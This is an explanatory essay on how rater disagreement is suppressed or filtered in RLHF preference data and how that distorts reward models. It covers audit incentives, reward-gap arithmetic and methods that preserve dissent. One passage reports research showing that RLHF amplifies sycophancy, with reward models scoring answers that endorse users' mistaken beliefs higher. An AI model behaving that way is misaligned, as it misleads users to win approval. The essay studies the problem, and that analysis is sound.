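Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, assigned workers to groups of three in which exactly one person disagreed. One task used MicroTalk's set of sentences. In the other, workers judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two.

Every member had to write at least one comment in each of two rounds, then privately choose a final answer or mark the case as irresolvable. Workers with few disputed cases got other items to label, so nobody could save time by guessing what the others would say. An audit triggered by disagreement lacks this protection if raters can skip the extra work by agreeing with the majority.

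Discussion made workers significantly more accurate on the 25 sentences with official answers. The researchers also let two groups reconsider their answers without discussion. One group of 26 workers saw how others had answered, while the other group of 24 was given no new information. Neither group was detectably more accurate than workers giving their first answers. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but learning that other people disagree doesn't seem to help much. A reviewer who asks for the dissenter's reasons without offering any may therefore miss most of the benefit of discussion.

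About half of the disputes that began two against one ended with everyone choosing the majority's answer. In the rest, the group stayed divided or adopted the minority's answer. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure discourages groupthink, but the result doesn't show that minorities won as often as majorities did. The workers also had a financial reason to agree, since they were promised 50 cents for each disputed case in which every member chose the correct answer. One holdout could make the others lose their bonus, much as one participant's errors could make a group lose its theatre tickets in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

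The sarcastic reviews had no official answer, so there was no way to tell whether a dissenter who changed sides had corrected a mistake or abandoned a reasonable reading. Across both tasks, groups were less likely to agree on cases that members described as subjective, vaguely defined or full of contradictory evidence. Members gave these descriptions after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

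Chess programs can rank moves, so researchers can measure how often discussion makes players' choices worse. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) asked players to choose one of five moves, discuss the position in a small group and then choose again. Players scored 1 for the move the program ranked best, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552, but scores improved in only 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114. A developer who lets raters discuss a political answer has no comparable ranking to identify the discussions that made the labels worse.

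### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues report agreement of about 95% on comparisons that OpenAI's researchers had discussed, and 65% to 80% on others. The researchers had no answer key for their summaries either, so the higher agreement doesn't show whether their judgments improved.

Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of summaries, each pair has one right answer, and each person independently gets 80 right. On average, both are right on 64 pairs, both are wrong on 4, and they disagree on 32. They then discuss those 32 until they agree.

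| Who gives way on the 32 disputed pairs | Agreement before | Agreement after | Joint answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the person who is wrong | 68% | 100% | 96 |
| Each person equally often, right or wrong | 68% | 100% | 80 |
| Always the person who is right | 68% | 100% | 64 |

Agreement rises by the same amount in each case, but accuracy can rise, stay at 80% or fall. The four shared mistakes always remain, because raters don't discuss items they agree on. Similarly, HelpSteer2's rising kappa doesn't establish whether its labels became more accurate.

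Higher agreement can still be useful. OpenAI's researchers wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, so settling on a common standard was part of the work. Agreement would be less useful to a developer who wanted to know how much the public's standards differ.

Raters can also agree more because they have seen the expected answer. Zhu and colleagues hired annotators to label what each message in the chess discussions was doing, such as proposing a move or asking for a reason. During training, their agreement with reference labels rose from 65.4% to 92.3% after they had seen those labels. The researchers treat this as a sign that the annotators responded to feedback, not as a measure of how reliably they would label on their own.

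A smaller increase in OpenAI's project is better evidence of quality, at least by the researchers' standard, because nobody had to change an answer to produce it. Single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time.

Medical laboratories face a similar problem when two tests conflict. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 conflicting results between a new test for respiratory infections and an established one. A third test supported the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The researchers left the original results unchanged because the third test had its own limitations and they had used it only on samples with conflicting results. Similarly, a reviewer who examines only disputed ratings can make mistakes and will miss any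 errors that raters agree on.

In a later OpenAI project on summarizing whole books, a second labeler often gave detailed feedback on a task, and the first labeler could then respond (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A reply lets the first labeler point out anything the second missed. The paper's description of this step doesn't mention disagreement as the trigger or report how often either labeler changed their mind, so it doesn't show whether the replies improved the data.

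### Corrected mistakes against suppressed judgments

Whether an audit does more good than harm depends heavily on how many dissenting ratings are mistakes. Out of 100 dissenting ratings, let e be the number of mistakes, and treat the rest as legitimate minority judgments. Suppose the audit corrects a share r of the mistakes, and a share s of the legitimate judgments turn into agreement with the majority. Then:

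mistakes corrected = e × r

judgments suppressed = (100 − e) × s

With r = 0.7 and s = 0.4, the results are:

| Mistakes among 100 dissenting ratings | Corrected | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 8 |
| 20 | 14 | 32 |

These inputs are illustrative, and none of the experiments above measured r or s for an audit of a rater pool. At these rates, the audit corrects more ratings than it suppresses if more than about 36 of the 100 are mistakes.

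The number of mistakes among the dissenting ratings (e) often matters more than the rate at which questioning corrects mistakes (r) or suppresses legitimate dissent (s). Suppose 80 of 100 dissenting ratings are mistakes. An audit that corrected only 30% of them would fix 24 ratings, more than the 20 it could suppress even if every legitimate dissenter gave in. If only 20 were mistakes, an audit that corrected all of them would fix 20 ratings, but it would suppress 32 legitimate ones if 40% of the legitimate dissenters gave in.

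Dissenting labels are likely to be mistakes on simple factual questions that most raters answer correctly. Mistakes may be much less common for hate speech, since the raters who disagreed in *HateXplain* don't seem to have read carelessly. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the words they highlighted had an average overlap of 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.568 for raters who chose the same label.

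The calculation leaves out one possible benefit. In the paracetamol case, one legitimate dissent can lead to four corrections, but only if the reviewer can change the majority's answers as well as the dissenter's.

It also counts only the ratings under review. A rater who gives in once may hide similar views later, while correcting a mistake may not prevent the next one unless the reviewer explains the rule behind it. If so, the harm could extend to more ratings than the benefit.

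A developer who judges an audit by its overall results can miss harm on contested questions. Suppose the two rows of the table describe 100 dissents on factual questions and 100 on political ones in the same project. Auditing all 200 corrects 70 mistakes and suppresses 40 legitimate judgments, which looks worthwhile if a correction and a suppressed judgment count equally. Auditing only the factual questions corrects 56 mistakes and suppresses 8 legitimate judgments, so the developer gives up 14 corrections but keeps 32 legitimate judgments.

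## How much does suppressed dissent change the reward model?

How much suppressed ratings change a reward model depends on the pair of responses being compared as well as the number of ratings suppressed. The same amount of switching can double the score gap between one pair of responses, reverse the order of a second pair and barely affect a third. No published study seems to have measured how often raters in a pool suppress dissent, so any estimate of the effect has to assume a rate.

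### A wider gap between the same two responses

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, and A is also the reference answer. If everyone reports their own view, a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits the ratings exactly puts A ahead by:

ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

If half of the minority switches, the developer sees 85% for A, and the gap becomes:

ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

Both models score A higher, but the second gives A a much higher probability of being preferred. If p is the share of raters who really prefer A and s is the suppression rate, the developer sees a share of p + (1 − p)s preferring A. The table gives the resulting gaps.

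| Raters who really prefer A | Gap with no switching | Gap if 10% of the minority switches | Gap if half of it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.73 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.06 | 3.66 |

In relative terms, switching distorts the closest questions most. When half the minority gives in, the gap grows sixfold on a 55–45 question and by only a quarter on a 95–5 question. Careless clicking shrinks the gap. If a fifth of the raters in the 70% example choose at random, the observed share falls to 66% and the gap to 0.66.

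If the whole minority gives in, as when the split on the conscription answer goes from 4–1 to 5–0, no finite gap in reward scores fits the ratings best, so training could keep widening the gap forever. In practice the gap stays finite, partly because developers stop training early. OpenAI's summary project made one pass through its comparisons, and Nvidia made two through HelpSteer2.

A wider gap can also change the order of other responses, because each response gets a single score that covers all its qualities. Suppose 75% of raters prefer an answer with sources to the same answer without them, a gap of 1.10, and suppose the two preferences add up. If B cites sources and A doesn't, B should win by 1.10 − 0.85, or 0.25. If half the minority switches on the political question but nobody switches on sources, A wins by about 0.6. The reward model then scores the unsourced answer higher, although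 no rater has changed their mind.

### When the less popular response wins

Switching can also directly reverse a result if the reference answer isn't the one most raters prefer. Suppose the researchers prefer A, but only 45% of raters do. If 30% of the others switch, A gains 16.5 percentage points and appears to win with 61.5%. The reward model then learns a gap of +0.47 instead of −0.20.

A much lower suppression rate would have been enough. A draws level when:

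s = (0.5 − p)/(1 − p)

If 45% of raters prefer an answer, about 9% of the others must switch to it to bring its support to 50%. The required share is 17% if 40% prefer the answer, and 37.5% if 20% do.

This is a distortion only if the developer wanted the raters' views. A company that hires raters to apply its own policy, the first of Coyne's three roles, would regard 61.5% as an improvement on 45%. The same reversal could happen with a peer majority as the reference, if most raters prefer B but wrongly believe that most others prefer A.

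### Removing ratings instead of changing them

For HelpSteer2, Nvidia kept the three closest ratings out of as many as five, and removing the others can change a response's score. Suppose the first three raters give a response 4, 3 and 1 on the 0 to 4 scale, and the two extra raters give it 4 and 1. All five ratings average 2.6, while the three closest (4, 4 and 3) average 3.67.

A rival response that gets 3 from all three of its raters would beat the first response by 3 to 2.6 if every rating counted, but it loses by 3 to 3.67 after the filter. The filter moves a divided response's average toward whichever end has the tighter cluster, so it can lower a score as well as raise it. Ratings of 0, 1, 3, 0 and 3 average 1.4, but the three left after the filter average 0.33.

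Majority voting has a similar effect on comparisons. If 70% of raters prefer a certain kind of answer and five independent raters vote on each pair, it wins the majority in about 84% of pairs. A reward model trained only on the winners learns a gap of 1.64, almost as large as when half the minority switches. The two effects compound, so if half the minority switches and the developer then takes a majority of five, the share rises to 97% and the gap to 3.60.

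### How a few checks can affect most of the labels

Removal can affect only ratings that somebody compares with a reference, which were a small part of the total in OpenAI's summary project. But a rater who can't tell which questions the developer will check has to treat them all alike, so switching can affect every rating.

Suppose raters judge 10,000 contested pairs once each, with a true split of 70% for response A and 30% for B, and the developer checks a tenth of the pairs. Discarding every rating for B in that tenth removes 300 of the 3,000 ratings for B and raises the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.95. If raters instead switch half of all B ratings to A, 1,500 ratings change, about 1,350 of them on unchecked pairs, and the gap rises to 1.73. Even switching only 10% of them raises the gap slightly more than discarding all the dissent in the checked pairs.

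Rare checks weaken a rater's incentive to switch, as in the earlier example. But even a small sample of checks can matter a great deal to a rater if the developer uses agreement scores to decide whom to keep.

Removal is also easier to detect and undo. Zhang and colleagues, for example, restored Nvidia's filtered ratings. With switching, if 85% of labels favor A, it could be that 15% of raters prefer B and nobody switched, that 20% prefer B and a quarter of them switched, or that 30% prefer B and half of them switched. All three produce identical data, so no analysis of these labels alone can distinguish them.

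Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the new raters switch their answers too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about a different, still hypothetical bias, in which stressful work shifts what raters prefer. Random errors tend to cancel as ratings accumulate, but a shift in one direction stays in the average, so a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. In one of their illustrations, a shift from 50% to 53% adds just 0.12 to a reward gap.

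### What further training does with an overconfident reward

That 0.12 can grow in the last stage of training. Developers usually offset the pull toward high scores with a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the starting model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the ideal result of this trade-off. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, then after training:

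odds of A over B = (share of raters for A / share for B)^(1/β)

β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the language model's answers match the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

| Penalty (β) | Chance of A if raters report 70–30 | Chance of A if raters report 85–15 |
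|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.999997% |

Honest ratings alone therefore don't protect the minority answer, B. At a penalty of 0.1, the model writes B about once in 4,800 answers without switching and once in 34 million with it, a difference few users would notice. Suppression matters more when training changes the model less or when the starting model already favors B. If the starting model writes B 999 times in 1,000, B still makes up about 17% of answers after training on honest ratings, but only about one in 34,000 after training on ratings inflated by switching.

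The formula describes a perfectly optimized model, and real training stops short of that, but results from Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI give some idea of what doubling the gaps can do. They trained summarizers against the same reward model with penalties of 0.10 and 0.05. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by it, so halving the penalty is equivalent to doubling every reward. The KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point rose from 3.8 at the higher penalty to 19.0 at the lower one. Switching wouldn't double every gap, though, so a developer couldn't cancel its effect by doubling the penalty.

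Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show the amplification in existing reward models. Their paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studies chatbots' tendency to endorse users' mistaken beliefs. They prove that if raters favor agreeable answers strongly enough, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score such answers higher on average, and that training the chatbot on those scores then makes it more agreeable.

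The researchers also took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and selected the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer endorsed the mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement, and less often on the others.

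Switching could bias a reward model toward the expected reference answer in a similar way, though Shapira and colleagues didn't test this. Picking the top-scoring answer depends only on the order of the scores. Uniformly wider gaps therefore wouldn't change which answer wins, but a reversal like the one from 45% to 61.5% could.

### Reward models trained on filtered ratings

OpenAI's reward model for summaries did better when its training data included low-confidence ratings, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with others didn't help. For each rater, OpenAI had set a confidence cutoff above which that person's ratings would match the researchers' choices 80% of the time on average. Stiennon and colleagues conclude that their attempts at filtering "generally hurt reward model accuracy".

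The paper gives no figures for the loss, which has at least two possible explanations. The discarded ratings may have contained real information about what people prefer, or the reward model may simply have needed more data, even of poor quality. All the workers had passed an agreement test before they started, which may already have removed the least reliable. The result is evidence against assuming that a rater who often disagrees is useless, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was legitimate.

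Nvidia's results seem to point the other way. In June 2024 a reward model trained on the heavily filtered HelpSteer2 topped RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, with 92.0%. Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, separately on each of four datasets. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with Open Assistant, 73.9% with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer, which had only one rater per response.

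The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because HelpSteer2 also had newer responses, more raters per response and clearer instructions than its predecessor, and Wang and colleagues report no model trained on the ratings they dropped. It does show that a model trained on heavily filtered ratings can still get an excellent benchmark score.

### Can a benchmark reveal lost dissent?

Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and a reward model passes if it scores the chosen response higher. A score gap of 0.85 counts the same as a gap of 1.73, so the benchmark can't detect overconfidence. It detects a reversed preference only if its chosen response is the one people really prefer.

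HelpSteer2's advantage disappears on Prior Sets, an optional part of RewardBench drawn from older preference datasets. The Llama model scored 66.5% with HelpSteer2, against 66.7%, 68.8% and 67.7% with the other three datasets. Nvidia's leading model scored 67.4%, while a model from Cohere reached 78.2%. These scores show that a large lead on one set of comparisons can disappear on another. They don't prove that the filter removed something valuable, because older datasets contain plenty of errors and some models may have trained on related data.

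*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) finds a similar pattern with seven reward models. They scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on correctness-based tasks from the second version of RewardBench, but only between 60.0% and 68.7% on subjective everyday tasks. Two models that were 12.8 points apart on the first test scored almost the same on the second. Even the strongest model, from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, whose developers reversed ratings that conflicted with their filter, stayed below 70% on the subjective tasks. If people split about 70 to 30 on such tasks, no model that picks one winner for everybody can score much above 70%.

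Some benchmark builders remove items that annotators disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which tests reward models on text, images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three PhD annotators ranked research reports independently and then discussed their inconsistent rankings to reach a consensus, which raised agreement from 63% to about 85%. Both are sensible ways to get a clear answer key, but they leave little or no data for testing whether a reward model can identify where people differ.

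Measuring a model's confidence doesn't solve the problem if majority labels are still the standard. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives an example in which people split 62%, 25% and 13% among three answers to a question. A model that assigns 62% to the first answer matches the share of people who chose it, but a common calibration test marks the model as underconfident because the test treats the majority label as 100% correct.

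### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues compared reward models' scores on response pairs that raters disagreed about with their scores on pairs that raters agreed about. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either one aggregated label per pair or every individual rating, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

The models scored divided pairs much like pairs where raters agreed. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores, the average difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed, 1.34 where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 where most raters called a tie. If the model had scored the strongly divided pairs as near-ties, their average difference would have been much closer to 0.86.

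Training on every rating lowered the models' confidence overall, but their confidence still didn't show which pairs were divisive. For MultiPref, the average probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to its preferred response on settled pairs fell from 79% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues then used each model's gaps to predict which pairs had divided people, with a smaller gap indicating more division. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen settled one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model scored 0.46 with aggregated labels and 0.44 with all ratings. Two large public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40.

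A score below 0.5 means that the model tended to be slightly more confident on pairs people disagreed about than on pairs they agreed about. The training data still included dissent, so losing dissent can't fully explain why reward models are overconfident. One likely reason is that most pairs have few ratings, and the model has to predict from the text alone whether a new pair will be divisive.

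An AI judge behaved similarly. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of settled ones.

Reward models also predict people's preferences less well when several answers are valid. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators looked at 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The estimates were informed guesses about other people's preferences, so the experiment did not test the reward model against actual votes.

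### Training methods that keep the spread of ratings

The simplest way to use disagreement is to train on vote shares. If seven of ten raters prefer A, the target for A is 70% rather than 100%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with majority labels on four datasets. Majority labels produced larger reward gaps, as expected, but not consistently worse accuracy. With MultiPref data, a small Llama model scored 75.9% on RewardBench after learning majority labels and 71.7% after learning vote shares. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, it scored 57.1% with majority labels and 59.3% with vote shares.

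The difference was clearer when language models were trained further against the reward models. Those trained against the majority-label model soon began to exploit its errors, and their quality fell quickly. Fang and colleagues didn't see the same quick fall with the vote-share model. They measured quality with another reward model, so people might have judged the answers differently.

Vote shares have a weakness of their own. A small gap can mean that everybody finds two responses about equally good, or that half the raters love one and half love the other. Some newer methods therefore give each response an average reward r and a spread s, where a wide spread means that people value the response very differently:

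P(A preferred to B) = Φ((rA − rB)/√(sA² + sB²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Zhang and colleagues built such a model and trained it on all the ratings. It predicted preferences about as accurately as the standard models. At identifying divided pairs, it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicted how many raters would give each helpfulness score reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are meaningfully better than guessing but far from reliable.

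Comparisons alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every r and every s leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels per response, which record whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0, but the spread is 2.

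With these extra labels, the MultiPref model's RewardBench accuracy rose to as much as 82.1%, and further training stayed stable. But the labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from the information they add about which answers are good, rather than from better use of disagreement.

A developer still has to decide what to do with the spread. Fang and colleagues got better results when they marked down answers with a wide spread before choosing among several. This favours answers that nobody minds over answers that some people love and others dislike. That may be sensible for a general chatbot, but it doesn't give the minority the answer it preferred.

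Slocum and colleagues change the last stage of training instead. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. At one setting, if the starting model has no preference between the answers, the trained model's answers match the raters' split. For example, if 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the model gives A 70% of the time. In practice, they found that quality began to fall at high levels of variety and that a setting between the matching one and standard training worked best. They suggest that giving the majority some extra weight can help when part of the disagreement is random error.

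Developers may also be able to fix overconfidence without the individual ratings. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested models that rate the severity of cyberbullying, using comments with five human labels each. It used the Brier score (lower is better) to measure how far predictions were from the spread of those labels. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.294. Adjusting its confidence afterwards, again using only majority labels, lowered the score to 0.164, close to the 0.155 of a model trained on the full spread. In experiments with images, by contrast, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that the full set of human answers carried detail that models couldn't recover from single labels. Neither result concerns reward models.

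All these methods depend on honest ratings somewhere in the process. If half of a 30% minority has switched, A gets 85% of the votes, and Slocum and colleagues' method at its proportional setting will produce A 85% of the time. Recalibration to majority labels also fails if switching has changed the majority. A project can also lose dissent before a sophisticated method can use it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* represents rewards as distributions, but its role-play data includes only labels that at least two experts agreed on.

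Padmakumar and colleagues try to fill the gap with simulated raters. They had an AI model judge each training pair ten times and required a larger difference in reward when its judgments were unanimous than when they were split. This raised the correlation with people's estimated preferences from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several valid answers, and left it almost unchanged on the others. The method could flag the conscription answer as contested even after all five raters had called it balanced, if the simulated raters disagreed about it. But that disagreement would be the AI model's estimate of what people think, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that such estimates may misrepresent the people being simulated.

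## How can a pipeline check quality without discouraging dissent?

Training on the spread of ratings helps only if raters report their own views, so a developer needs checks that catch careless work without discouraging honest disagreement. Most of the methods needed already exist, though few projects combine them.

### Choosing whom to question

The simplest change is to question raters at random. In the conscription case, the platform would pick one of the five raters at random and ask for an explanation without mentioning the other answers. Raters who honestly disagree would then face no extra burden.

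To avoid discouraging dissent, a pipeline has to query dissenting and agreeing ratings at the same rate, not in equal numbers. Suppose 20 of 100 ratings dissent, and a developer queries all 20 plus 20 of the other 80. A dissenting rating is then certain to be queried, while an agreeing one has only a 25% chance. A rater who gets a query can also infer a 50% chance of having dissented, up from 20%. With equal rates, dissenting doesn't make a query more likely, and getting a query gives a rater no evidence of having dissented.

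On questions that most raters get right, random audits find fewer mistakes than audits of lone dissenters. A developer can still use disagreement to find doubtful factual ratings if the reviewer looks up the answer instead of contacting the raters. Random selection makes more sense for contested questions, where disagreement is poor evidence of a mistake.

A pipeline can also screen for signs of carelessness. For PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues tracked how long people took and removed clearly rushed work. Researchers at Meta used attention tests for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe these tests in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Only one response in each test was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other responses might be a recipe,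 a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Tests made up about 9% of the training tasks, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two. It is hard to think of a minority value that would lead someone to prefer an irrelevant response.

Speed is more ambiguous, because a rater may answer quickly from experience or because they hold a firm opinion. A quick answer is a reason to review more of that rater's work, not to delete the answer.

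### Asking everyone for reasons

MicroTalk's results suggest that having to write reasons can make raters more accurate, and the method doesn't require singling out dissenters. PrivacyAlign asked for a reason on every item. Community Alignment required raters to explain every choice during training and 28% of their annotations afterwards. It also instructed them to give their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

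Auditors graded a random sample of the training explanations as high, medium or low quality, and ran a similar audit during the main collection. The team removed raters who kept giving poor explanations, pasted in text or appeared to use AI. Across all its checks, it removed more than 350 people. A rater who preferred an unpopular response could stay in the pool by properly explaining why.

Asking for reasons on only some comparisons costs much less than asking for them on all. If a reason takes a minute to write and the rater earns $28 an hour, the lowest rate in the project, requiring a reason every time adds 47 cents per comparison. Requiring one on 28% of comparisons adds an average of 13 cents. The project paid by the hour, so writing reasons didn't reduce anyone's income. A form should probably ask for the reason after the choice, since Tetlock's participants shifted their views towards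 their listener's when they wrote down their thoughts first.

Grading explanations can introduce a bias against people who write less fluently. Community Alignment's raters had to explain their choices in English so that managers could audit every region, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. A careful rater in Brazil who wrote "more respect for family" might get a lower grade than an American who made the same point in three polished sentences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent places where people don't speak English. They don't report grades by language, so the size of any fluency bias is unknown.

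PrivacyAlign used an AI model to flag vague explanations. The researchers then manually reviewed raters with many flags and removed all the work of those they confirmed as low quality. Manual review protects raters who write tersely but choose carefully. It is less effective at catching careless raters, because a chatbot can produce a very specific explanation for a choice that nobody thought about.

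A developer could test for fluency bias by rewriting a few hundred explanations in plainer or clumsier English, without changing the point, and having different auditors grade each version. If the clumsier versions get lower grades, the audit is partly measuring writing skill. The same method works for bias against unpopular choices, since a reason like "it covers both sides in more depth" can support either response. Letting raters write in their own language would also help, though the developer would then have to pay for translation or more auditors.

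### Comparing raters with themselves

A hidden repeat is a question that a rater gets again later without warning. The developer compares the rater's two answers, so other people's opinions don't affect the check.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this method with checking raters against an expert. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of the items and picks at random on the rest:

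chance of matching the expert = 1/2 + cη/2

chance of matching one's own earlier answer = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

c measures how strongly attentive raters and experts lean the same way. If 70% of each would prefer response A on every item, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. δ allows for attentive people changing their minds. At δ = 0.2, a fully attentive rater gives the same answer again 90% of the time.

| Rater | Matches the expert | Matches own earlier answer |
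|---|---|---|
| Always attentive | 58% | 90% |
| Attentive half the time | 54% | 70% |
| Always random | 50% | 50% |

With these numbers, a developer who accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction needs either roughly 1,700 expert-checked items or about 40 repeats to tell an always attentive rater from a half-attentive one. Real datasets contain some easier comparisons, but Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 items per rater on three of the four datasets they examined. They point out that a company with enough experts to do that could have them rate everything instead.

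The model assumes that careless raters answer at random, so someone who always clicks on the left-hand response would get a perfect score. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) avoids this problem by reversing the order of the two responses when a pair is shown again after a long delay. In that study, people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Different people agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. Raters can evidently hold steady views and still disagree with one another.

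Reversing the order of the responses won't catch a rater who always picks the longer one. To catch that rater, the developer needs gold items on which the longer response is plainly worse.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project that combined several of these checks when it collected ratings of offensive tweets. Each batch of 40 questions included one attention check, two repeats and two tweets that the researchers had already labelled and had chosen because they expected nobody to disagree about them. If a rater got at least two of the five checks wrong, the project dropped the batch, which removed 12% of the data. If every check had two possible answers, a rater clicking at random would pass about 19% of the time, while a rater who gets each check right 95% of the time would lose about one batch in 44. An unusual opinion on the other 35 tweets wouldn't count against anyone.

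Raters sometimes change their answers for reasons other than carelessness. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies how much a common rhetorical construction annoys readers of research papers. For each annotator and batch, the researchers repeated 40 early items under new identifiers to measure drift. One annotator reported that the work had changed what they noticed. Repeating items also takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can tire people and cause the carelessness that the check is supposed to detect.

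Repeats also cannot detect a rater who misunderstands the instructions the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of people who read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each person could be perfectly consistent while rating a different quality.

A strict cutoff would also remove many ordinary raters. The median rater in PluriHarms gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than a third of similar prompts, although some of those prompts differed in how harmful they were. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of this inconsistency, so a filter based on it probably wouldn't target a particular group, but it would have made the PluriHarms rater pool stricter about harm.

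### Hiding the vote and keeping the first answer

A reviewer who knows that four people said "balanced" and one said "slanted" knows which answer is unusual. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. This agreement is better evidence for the crowd's labels than approval from someone who had seen the vote. The expert also disagreed with a few unanimous labels, which an audit triggered by dissent would not have examined.

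On a contested question, though, the expert's opinion is only one more opinion. A blind reviewer can check whether each rating follows the instructions, then read the raters' reasons in random order with no vote count. This takes more work than looking at one flagged rating. The message to the rater also has to be neutral. If the platform contacts only dissenters, raters will soon work out that being contacted means they disagreed with the majority, even if the message doesn't say so.

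Storing a rater's first rating takes almost no effort. The platform locks it with a timestamp before the rater sees a comment, a vote or an AI suggestion, and records any revision separately. If a rater approves a dangerous dose of paracetamol and then corrects the rating after reading the packet, the developer should train on the revised answer. If a rater changes "slanted" to "balanced" after a call with a reviewer, the developer has both answers and can ask what changed. PrivacyAlign already collects answers in this order.

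A stored first answer can't reveal switching by someone who has already learned from earlier queries what the reviewers expect.

### Paying for honesty instead of agreement

The simplest payment rule without an answer key is output agreement, which pays raters for matching one another. It gives anyone who expects to be in the minority a reason to switch. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed an alternative in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, define the score as:

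score for an answer = ln(actual share who gave it / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and the full version also rewards accurate predictions. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a small minority gave it.

Suppose raters who find the conscription answer slanted expect 35% of a large pool to say so, while raters who find it balanced expect only 15%. Each group also knows roughly what the other expects. A rater who finds the answer slanted will then think that the average prediction for "slanted" is about 20%, well below their own 35%, so "slanted" looks like the better answer to give. The table compares the two payment rules from each rater's point of view.

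| Rater's own view | Answer given | Expected truth serum score | Expected chance of matching another rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | Slanted | +0.55 | 35% |
| Slanted | Balanced | −0.17 | 65% |
| Balanced | Balanced | +0.04 | 85% |
| Balanced | Slanted | −0.13 | 15% |

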